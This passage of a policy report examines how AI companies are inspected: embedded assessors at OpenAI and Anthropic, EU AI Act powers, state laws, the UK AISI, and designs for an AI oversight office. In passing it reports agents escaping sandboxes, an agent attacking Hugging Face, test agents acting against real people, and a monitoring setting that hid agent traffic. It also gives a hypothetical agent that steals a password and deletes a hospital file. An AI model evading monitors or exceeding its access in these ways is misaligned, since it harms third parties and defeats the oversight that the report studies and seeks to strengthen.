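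OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inside of AI models). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects most of the terms, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details the lab's own. The table compares these terms with those of METR's arrangement at Anthropic. "Reinforcement learning" is training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success.

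| Assessor | Subject | Main access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | No veto; narrow redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
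| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and approved staff | Redactions, and a special rule for what staff say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | A handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected tests | Redactions, and no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
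| Goodfire at OpenAI | Problems inside models during training | The models' internal workings | Some findings; the main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's terms are much narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot, since nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but says it doesn't meet the promise. He thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work, and he has a point, because an assessor whose findings go mainly to the company is closer to an internal auditor.

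The limits on talking to staff are the most serious. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told MPR News that only two of the four assessors appear to have permission to speak to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an engineer with a complaint about a manager is unlikely to use that route. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

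Apollo also can't publish something it learned only from a conversation with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule is reasonable because a casual remark may be wrong or out of date, but it gives the company's official account priority over what people who know what happened say. That is how MI5's false assurance about Agent X survived for so long. Apollo did win the right to report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and an oversight office would want at least the same right.

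Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but can't publish results about it. This keeps the public from learning about the kind of model that attacked Hugging Face. Transluce will give its full findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee. The committee resembles a British minister who receives the secret version of a report, except that no parliament can question the committee.

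### Payment, delay and the right to leave

Money could compromise even an assessor with perfect access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for its largest assessment but accepted free use of the company's models. Transluce isn't taking payment either, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides its devices.

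Nonprofits can afford to work like this for a few small projects, but probably not at every large developer all year round. Anthropic has also turned to the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture is large enough to meet that test, but it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with developers.

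Companies also want time to respond before anyone publishes. OpenAI's principles for assessors, described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, September 2026), include time to fix problems first. Security researchers accept a similar rule for software flaws, and it makes sense for a hole in a monitoring system because early publication could help someone exploit it. There is less reason to delay publishing a finding that a company missed its own safety commitments.

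OpenAI's pilots with Apollo Research and Transluce end on fixed dates. Apollo has a team of six for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce has six weeks from early December. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. An assessor who hopes for a second contract has a reason to be lenient during the first.

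METR has been frank about this pressure. In early 2026 it assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* discloses that each company could withdraw silently until it approved the release of its information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and left. METR also admits that it needed good relations with the companies, rarely contested redactions, and sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor important to its conclusions.

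In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, they have social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority they have. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The criticism about authority is correct, and goodwill at METR can't fix the problem. The criticism about independence is harder to judge, because METR has published findings that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic.

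### What inside access has uncovered

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its own staff, which METR criticised for its small sample and its framing. The summary of the survey had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Each answer matters in a survey that small, and a reader could not have noticed the error without the underlying responses.

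Access has also exposed gaps in how Anthropic monitors its own agents. A METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. Tests of a finished model don't reveal such faults, because the faults are in the company's own systems. OpenAI has worked with METR to stress-test OpenAI's monitors and has preliminarily agreed to another test, according to an OpenAI statement that Mowshowitz quotes.

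In its assessment of four companies, METR examined whether their internal agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents in early 2026 plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one that would be hard to shut down. It expected this to change within months.

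In the deepest look so far, METR studied how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks there and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, but this figure is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

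In August, Anthropic stated publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that in a confidential version of its report, the company gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and thought this more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. The public statement was therefore defensible, but it left out most of the doubt. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

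The public has to take much of METR's assessment on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss, which is better than what some intelligence overseers do in their annual reports. But another researcher who wanted to dispute METR's estimate would lack the best data for doing so.

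### The EU's legal powers

The European Union has the strongest legal powers over these companies. Its AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that carry "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, enforces these duties. Companies have had to follow the rules for new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its powers build up in steps:

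1. **Information.** Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents that the Act makes a developer keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. The demand must give its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the possible fines.
2. **Evaluation.** Under Article 92, the AI Office can test a model if that information isn't enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can demand access through the developer's software interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and it can appoint independent experts to do the work.
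3. **Measures.** Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. **Fines.** Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must first send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply.

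At several points, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the company before going further. If the company offers during that dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding.

The fines apply to breaches of the main duties, to unanswered demands for information, and to incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers that a developer gives intentionally or negligently. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. A negligent answer to the AI Office could cost a company more than the combined annual budget of every British oversight office, while an MI5 officer who gives IPCO a false assurance faces no specific penalty.

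Of the four levels of access, Article 92 clearly covers querying, and its wording is broad enough to support a demand for logs or internal workings. It is weaker on training and internal use. The Commission can demand documents about these, but none of the four articles lets officials enter a company's offices, search its systems or question its staff on oath. By contrast, the EU's Digital Services Act lets the Commission inspect the premises of very large online platforms. An AI Office official is therefore backed by stronger penalties than METR's six employees at Anthropic, but may well see less.

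The AI Office is also less independent than many of the bodies described earlier. It is part of the Commission, which both promotes and regulates Europe's AI industry. The Commission's leaders may also worry about a trade dispute with the United States.

### Whether the AI Act covers research models

The escaped agents could be the first big test of these powers, because it is unclear how far the Act covers a model a company is still developing or testing.

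A company that wanted to keep the AI Office out could point to the clear wording of Article 2, which excludes models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, as well as "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market. Lawmakers wanted to spare laboratories paperwork for every experiment. On this reading, an agent that breaks into another company's systems during a test is a matter for computer crime law, and the AI Office has no role until the agent's developer sells the model.

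The Commission could reply in several ways. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from the "development" of those models, as well as from their sale and use. That duty would make little sense if everything that happens during development were ignored. The exclusion also doesn't extend to testing "in real world conditions", and hacking a company has effects in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, which doesn't fit an accident well. Anthropic and OpenAI also both signed a 2025 code of practice that treats risk assessment as lasting throughout a model's life, though the code is voluntary and can't extend the law.

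Whether the law applies may depend largely on which model escaped. If the model was already on sale in Europe, the exclusion for testing before a model reaches the market is hard to apply. If the company never sold it, the Commission would have to argue that it was an earlier version of a model the company did sell, or that the escape revealed weaknesses in safeguards that also protect products on the market. A company could refuse to answer on the ground that the law doesn't apply, but it would risk a fine if the EU's courts disagreed. That risk may lead companies to give the Commission some answers long before a court rules.

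### California and New York

American states have mostly required AI companies to publish and report information, without giving officials a right to inspect those companies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and release a report with each new model. They must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

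That last duty expressly covers internal use, where the reach of the EU's Act is less clear. But the state receives the company's own summary, and SB 53 gives officials no right to demand the full version or test the model. IPCO's inspectors were in a similar position when the Foreign Office offered them summaries of documents it was withholding. The attorney general can use general powers to investigate a suspected breach and seek up to $1 million for each violation. The publicity would probably do more harm than the penalty to companies that spend billions on computing.

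SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls can count without an injury, but only if it does so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer might therefore never have to tell the state about an agent that hacks another company but hurts nobody and does not deceive the developer.

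SB 53 protects whistleblowers better. It forbids developers to punish safety employees who tell the authorities about a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. An OpenAI employee with such a concern would be safer reporting it to the California attorney general than to assessors working in OpenAI's offices.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, to assess large developers and report every year. The choice of department is promising because its staff already examine banks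 from the inside. But the act does not give the office a bank examiner's powers over AI companies or the AI Office's right to test a model, so it will depend heavily on what the companies file.

### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI, a research organisation inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has no statutory powers. No act requires a company to give it a model, answer its questions or wait for its results, and a minister could close it or change its role without asking Parliament.

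AISI has nonetheless obtained access that most statutory bodies lack, including to leading models before release and with their safeguards off. Companies have good reasons to agree. AISI has expert staff and contacts in British intelligence, and it tests for free. If it finds a dangerous ability before release, the developer can fix it quietly.

The Surveillance Camera Commissioner also worked by consent, with far fewer staff, and police forces listened to the advice when it suited them. AISI's position is stronger because companies want what it offers. But a company that expected a bad result could send the model late, restrict the tests or stop cooperating, and AISI could only complain. Its December report also includes a model code-named DERWENT, which escaped the weakest sandbox unnoticed in 32% of attempts. AISI did not disclose which company made it. There may be a sound reason, such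 as the model not yet being on sale, but a customer who wants to avoid DERWENT has no way to do so.

### Secrecy and security

Companies give two kinds of reason for limiting what inspectors see and publish. Anthropic says that some information about its safety work would help malicious actors, and that some, such as how much computing power it uses, is commercially sensitive. It told METR that its redactions were meant to remove details that "could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is not purely commercial, because publishing a method that speeds up AI development would make matters worse if AI is advancing too fast to control.

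But that is a reason to keep information from the public, and a weak reason to keep it from an inspector who can keep a secret. Intelligence overseers in Norway and the Netherlands read state secrets on the services' own premises, and the AI companies have copied the method by giving assessors company devices and desks on site. It is harder to settle who should decide what the public may read. At present the company makes the first decision and often the final one, and evidence it removes because it would help a competitor may also be embarrassing to the company.

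Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to secrecy for a different reason. An auditor can check a company's accounts in private because accountants have long agreed on how to do it. There is no agreed way to measure whether an AI system might escape human control, so an assessor's verdict rests on judgment, and other researchers need the evidence to evaluate that judgment. METR's estimate of research speed illustrates her point, since reasonable choices of method moved it from 1.1 to 2.9.

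The other worry is that inspectors will be less secure than the companies they inspect. In March 2026, attackers stole a key to METR's account for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. A small nonprofit with access to several leading developers is an obvious target, and a government office with the same access would be even more attractive to attackers.

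AISI had an accident of its own during a test of hacking ability, when agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, well outside their task. AISI reported the incident in August and paused its riskiest tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute then tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and reconsidered how it designs them, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI resumed most of its testing at the end of September.

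## Designs for an oversight office for advanced AI

METR, Apollo Research and AISI can study unreleased models because AI companies give them access. During 2025 and 2026, researchers, campaigners, members of the US Congress and some of the companies themselves published plans for inspectors whose access would not depend solely on the companies' permission. Most of these plans are American, as are most of the leading developers. The plans differ mainly on who should inspect and who should pay.

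### A new regulator

The published designs closest to a single AI commissioner are three proposals in the US Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a testing system for advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, judge the SAFE AI Act, a draft with sponsors from both parties, to be the strongest. Under that bill, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models gained new abilities. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, while the revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Both leave the testing to independent organisations.

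A single office could follow a problem from a company's training records to a customer's logs without another regulator's help. But concentrating oversight this way also gives a government one place to apply pressure. A regulator in the Commerce Department would answer to a secretary whom the President can dismiss, and after *Slaughter* Congress probably couldn't protect the regulator from dismissal either. Parliament could give a British commissioner much better protection.

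The Great American AI Act, a draft law from June 2026, would spread this risk by letting state attorneys general receive the companies' non-public reports and enforce the law alongside the federal government. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), one of the draft's sponsors, presented this as a way to avoid a "single point of failure". But up to fifty more offices would then have to protect the companies' secrets.

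Another weakness of the SAFE draft is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a separate bill from July that would also allow the government to shut down or restrict risky models. This power is of limited use until there are inspectors who can identify which model to stop.

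### More powers for existing bodies

An existing body already has staff, offices and security clearances. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* (June 2026) argued that the federal government has classified intelligence, secure computers and expertise in cyber and weapons defence that no company can match.

The Great American AI Act would build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the US government. LawAI, a legal research institute, explains that CAISI would move out of the national standards agency and run new transparency and auditing rules. It would get $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). That is about five times IPCO's budget. But CAISI's own standards would be voluntary, and the draft would override state laws on AI development for three years.

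A testing body that depends on companies' goodwill may find it hard to start policing them. More broadly, a commentary in Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that a federal review would be no better than trusting the companies' executives if it were staffed from the intelligence community and directly influenced by big technology companies. The same could happen to a new office, so this objection is mainly an argument for strong rules on appointments and money.

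### Inspectors stationed at the companies

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, is continuously present inside banks with more than $500 billion in assets. American slaughterhouses can't operate unless a federal inspector is there.

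In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) use these industries as models. They want outside evaluators to have the same access as company staff who do similar work. The company would grant any further request unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to share. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. They would take serious unresolved problems to the company's board and, as the system matured, to the government in exceptional cases.

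Their best evidence for working on site comes from METR's three weeks at Anthropic. METR found that changing a single setting made Anthropic's software misidentify the traffic from its own AI agents, so monitors were much less likely to check it. Someone without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems would probably have missed this. Short visits achieve less. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They couldn't query the model involved, and there was so much material that they had to leave a lot of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

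Michael Bennett, in *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, thinks that constant attention matters more than basing supervisors at the company. Drawing on work by the legal scholar Peter Wills, Bennett describes supervisors who can demand almost any document, attend meetings, question staff and choose what to investigate. British bank regulators mostly do this without being permanently based at the banks. This kind of supervision is expensive. In 2014 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest banking groups. But Bennett counts only three to six American companies at the frontier of AI, so teams of that size would need at most 120 people in total.

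The comparison is weakest on measurement. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of damage to a reactor core, and banks have standard measures of possible losses, but AI has no equivalent. Bennett thinks this strengthens the case for flexible supervision over fixed rules. The lack of such measures also makes it easier for a company to dispute an inspector's conclusions.

### Licensed private auditors

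Under this design, a public body licenses private firms, and developers must hire one of them. Governments are already moving toward this design. Charnock and colleagues cite an Illinois measure, SB 315, that requires large developers to commission an annual independent audit. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

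Miles Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance for audits of frontier AI in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). According to the summary in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), auditors at the highest level would look for active deception through continuous monitoring, short-notice inspections and tests that destroy samples of hardware. Brundage and colleagues don't think this level is feasible yet.

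A variant would put one industry-funded body in charge, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. A contributor to Lawfare, a legal publication, proposed this for AI in April 2026. Google adopted the idea in June, and Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, backed it in July. The same month, Claims Journal (2026) reported that the Treasury Secretary had helped develop a similar plan. Technology leaders had complained that the government's efforts to slow the release of new models were improvised, and a standing body would give them more certainty.

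The main difficulty with an industry body is its funding, as it is with embedded assessors, and such a body may also write rules that suit its members. The Council on Foreign Relations article *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* proposes that no AI company's money should influence the standards, though companies could pay for shared testing tools. It adds that no institution, public or private, has yet evaluated frontier AI at scale. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) similarly criticizes OpenAI's blueprint for relying on private assessors who don't yet exist and an evaluator that can't block a release.

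ARI (2026), an American campaign group, sensibly proposes that government examiners check the companies first, and that licensed firms help only once the market is strong enough to resist *capture*, in which overseers come to serve the people they oversee. A public office could also collect the fees and choose each company's auditor, so that no auditor relied on the company it had just examined for its next contract.

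### An inspector general for government AI

Officials can also misuse AI. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, by the research group Forethought, notes that soldiers and civil servants sometimes refuse or delay unlawful orders, but AI agents might not. AI companies are badly placed to act as a check because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data. Forethought therefore wants agencies to log their use of AI and preserve the logs as federal records. It also proposes software that would alert a court or a congressional committee to suspicious behaviour.

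Someone then has to investigate the alerts. Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* (2025) calls for independent inspectors backed by law. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes using inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Each agency would also have its own AI audit unit, and a central office would review the systems with the greatest impact.

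Inspectors general know their agencies and have a legal right to the records, but recent events show how fragile this form of oversight is. After the dismissals of 2025, more than 70% of the posts that need Senate confirmation were vacant, up from 32%, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Weakening the watchdogs*. In *Oversight diminished*, the same organisation reports that inspector general offices in cabinet departments have lost an average of more than 19% of their staff since December 2024. Public Citizen's *Undoing Accountability* lists databases on immigration enforcement and border crossings that the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general can no longer use or never could, despite the Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016.

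*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes a law that would bar the executive from using advanced AI in areas that are easy to abuse, such as criminal investigation and domestic intelligence, until Congress had approved the particular system. The President would have to describe the system, its safeguards, test results and authorised users. Agencies could still build prototypes. Congress would get its own office of AI experts.

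O'Keefe concedes that a gridlocked and polarised Congress might judge the technology badly or block useful systems, but thinks that automating the executive without stronger congressional oversight would be disastrous. His argument is persuasive for a handful of dangerous systems, but if members had to vote on hundreds, few would read the proposals.

### The clauses a law would need

Whichever design a legislature prefers, the law would have to settle the same practical matters:

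| Subject | What the law should provide | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The office decides what it needs; the other side can protest, but only after handing it over | The Foreign Office withheld documents for ten months |
| People, logs and models | Private interviews, evidence on oath, direct searches and tests of unreleased models | METR and Redwood Research couldn't query the model they were investigating |
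| Records | Companies and agencies keep logs, settings and old model versions, and delete nothing after an incident | MI5 had no notes of nine disputed calls |
| Incidents | A report within 24 hours if harm is continuing and 72 hours otherwise, even if nobody is hurt | California's definition can miss a hacking agent that injures no one |
| Misleading the office | Fines for the organisation, penalties for people who knowingly lie, and a duty to correct mistakes | MI5's false assurance to IPCO carried no specific penalty |
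| Whistleblowers | Staff and contractors can contact the office without telling their employer | Apollo must involve OpenAI if an unapproved employee contacts it |
| Pausing | The office can stop an activity for two weeks; a court must approve anything longer | IPCO can't halt bad practice that needs no warrant |
| Appointment and removal | The legislature nominates the head for one long term and alone can remove them | Dismissals left the American privacy board without a quorum |
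| Funding | The legislature votes money for several years and pays for each new duty | IPCO took on eight duties without extra funding |
| Vacancies | A deputy takes over at once with full powers | About 550 cases waited for a biometrics commissioner |
| Redaction | Narrow grounds, a deadline, and a note wherever a cut affects a conclusion | A finished IPCO report waited 145 days for publication |
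| Technical staff | A minimum number of full-time specialists | IPCO's six technical advisers work 20 days a year each |
| Coverage | Developers, their suppliers and every public body that uses their models | In *Bridges*, the supplier kept its training data secret |

A reporting deadline works only if the company knows it has had an incident. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026) points out that several days passed before anyone identified an OpenAI model as responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. The deadline should therefore run from when a company first has reason to suspect one of its models, and victims should be able to report incidents too.

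Penalties for misleading the office could make employees say as little as possible. To reduce this risk, an AI law could copy Scotland's ban on using compelled answers against the person who gave them, with an exception for lies.

### One incident under three sets of powers

Suppose a tax authority hires an AI company to find organised fraud. The company runs an unreleased model as an agent on its own servers and connects it to the authority's files, which include telephone records. When the agent can't confirm a suspect's address, it finds a password in an old email, uses it to enter a hospital's network, and deletes a file that gets in its way. The hospital cancels surgery for two days. A month earlier, the company's engineers had seen the same model use a stolen password during training.

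An inspector would want to know what officials told the agent to do, what it did, what the company knew beforehand, and whether the model is still running for anyone else.

**Advisory code only.** An officer with the powers of the Surveillance Camera Commissioner can ask the tax authority whether it took account of the code. The authority can reply with a copy of its AI policy and leave out the logs, and the company doesn't have to reply. The officer can criticise both in an annual report, or ask to intervene if the hospital sues, but can't compel either to disclose more.

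**Investigatory Powers Commissioner type.** This officer can investigate because the authority obtained the telephone records with one of the powers the commissioner oversees. If the agent had worked only on tax returns, the case would have been outside the remit. Officials must hand over the contract, their instructions and any logs they hold, and give inspectors access to their systems. But the company is only a software supplier and isn't helping to carry out a warrant, so it has no duty to assist, and the inquiry is limited to the authority's own records. The inspectors may never learn about the stolen password in training. The commissioner's office can refuse new applications for telephone records, which would hamper the project, but it can't make the company switch off the model.

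**EU AI Office type.** If the training incident happened in the EU, the AI Office could demand the company's records, test the model and impose a fine for misleading answers, so it would have a good chance of discovering the incident. The company would find it hard to argue that an unreleased model is still research when a client is paying for the model's work. The office could restrict or withdraw the model, though *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the Act leaves such action to the Commission's discretion even after a serious incident.

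The AI Office cannot extend its inquiry to the tax authority, because these powers apply to the developer. If the contract forbids the developer to keep the client's data, the developer may not have the officials' instructions either. If the client were an intelligence service using the agent only for national security, the Act would probably not apply.

Offices of the last two types could answer all four questions if they worked together and the law let them exchange secret evidence. A legislature can therefore keep its regulators separate, but it has to make sure that someone can read the client's instructions together with the company's training records, since explaining the incident requires both.

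### Approval when systems change every week

*Certified Safe* (2024), an early design for licensing advanced AI, borrows from aviation. A regulator would certify a model for stated conditions, and any other deployment would be illegal.

Requiring approval before use is hard to apply to a system that keeps changing. Suppose six companies each make one important change a week, and each approval takes two inspectors two weeks. About 28 full-time inspectors could handle the resulting 312 approvals a year, so the cost is bearable. But by the time an approval arrived, the company would have two newer versions waiting. It would have to delay every improvement, including safety fixes, or use versions that nobody had approved. Yearly reviews would be even further behind. The technology chief of one American inspector general's office has warned that AI systems can change significantly within weeks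 (Bordoloi, 2026, *Federal Agencies Need Continuous AI Oversight, GSA AI Chief Says*).

The office could instead approve limits on what an agent may do, such as which systems it can reach, what data it can read and how many copies can run at once. The company could change the model freely inside those limits if it recorded each change and repeated a fixed set of tests. O'Keefe similarly suggests allowing some modifications to government systems in advance and forbidding others. Regulating large developers instead of individual models, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends, would also help, because a company's duties would continue when it replaced a model.

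Limits won't catch everything, so inspectors would have to keep testing after approval. For example, the setting that METR found at Anthropic gave the agents no new abilities, but it could hide the agents from the monitors. Prior approval makes most sense for steps that nobody can undo, such as publishing the numbers that make up a model, which lets anyone copy it.

### Keeping inspectors independent

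Bennett distinguishes "material" capture, in which supervisors are lenient with a company that might hire them, from "cultural" capture, in which they come to share the outlook of the people they see every day. Supervisors are especially exposed to capture because they have wide discretion and do much of their work in secret.

The nuclear and banking models have both failed at times. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid, although the plant had resident inspectors. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the commission had let the plant postpone a shutdown largely to spare its owner the cost. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its Federal Reserve supervisors, who had seen serious weaknesses but hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough. An AI inspector with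 excellent access could also fail to get serious problems fixed in time.

Wills's list of remedies, which Bennett quotes, includes moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years and making them wait several years before they can work for a company they supervised. American law requires certain senior bank examiners to wait only one year. Five years at one AI company would be too long, because the company could go through many generations of models in that time. But frequent moves waste inspectors' knowledge of the company they leave, and few people are qualified to do the job.

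Charnock and colleagues suggest that inspectors who don't work at the company should review the findings of those who do. Wills also recommends examining the same subject at several companies at once. This is probably the best protection, because an inspector who has got used to one company's weak monitoring will find it harder to excuse when a rival's is plainly better.

### Pay and the security of model access

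Most of the researchers who can evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, according to Tech Policy Press. An office that pays ordinary civil service salaries would struggle to hire them, and a long ban on returning to the industry would deter many. The office may have to pay former inspectors during the ban.

An oversight office with 120 inspectors would be affordable. If each inspector cost $500,000 a year including overheads, the staff would cost $60 million, less than the Great American AI Act would give CAISI. Computing would add to the bill. Financial regulators usually raise their money through fees on the industry, and an AI office could do the same if the law fixed the fee so that no company could pay less after a bad report.

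Inspectors also need access to models without creating a new way to steal them. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting and can read its systems but not alter them. Bennett wants the closest examination of AI models to happen at the company, so that inspectors don't take a copy away. METR's accidentally exposed connection supports this approach.

If inspectors work on a company's laptops, the company may learn what they are looking for. Charnock and colleagues warn that too much company control over access and notes could undermine an assessment's independence. The office could instead keep its own equipment in a sealed room on the company's site. The model would stay in the building, and the company wouldn't see the inspectors' searches or notes.

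### Models run abroad

A British office couldn't enter a laboratory in California without permission. It could make inspection a condition of selling to British public bodies, or of selling in Britain at all, as the EU does with its duties on developers. Either condition would give it little power over a foreign company that uses its best model only internally, even though the attack on Hugging Face began with internal testing. A company might also decide that a small market isn't worth the inspection.

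Bennett suggests that national AI supervisors follow shared international standards, as banking supervisors do. Britain could then rely on American inspectors if the United States had an office with adequate powers and shared its findings. The bills in Congress therefore matter to other countries.

Rival governments would trust each other's inspectors much less. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites at agreed points, and a country can refuse individual inspectors, partly to protect industrial secrets. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers using an AI system to read a company's code and report only forbidden research, so that foreign inspectors never see the rest. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the system had read the right code and that nobody had tricked it.

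Physical inspection of data centres is possible now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, but it takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but they can't learn from the count what an agent running on those chips did before they arrived.
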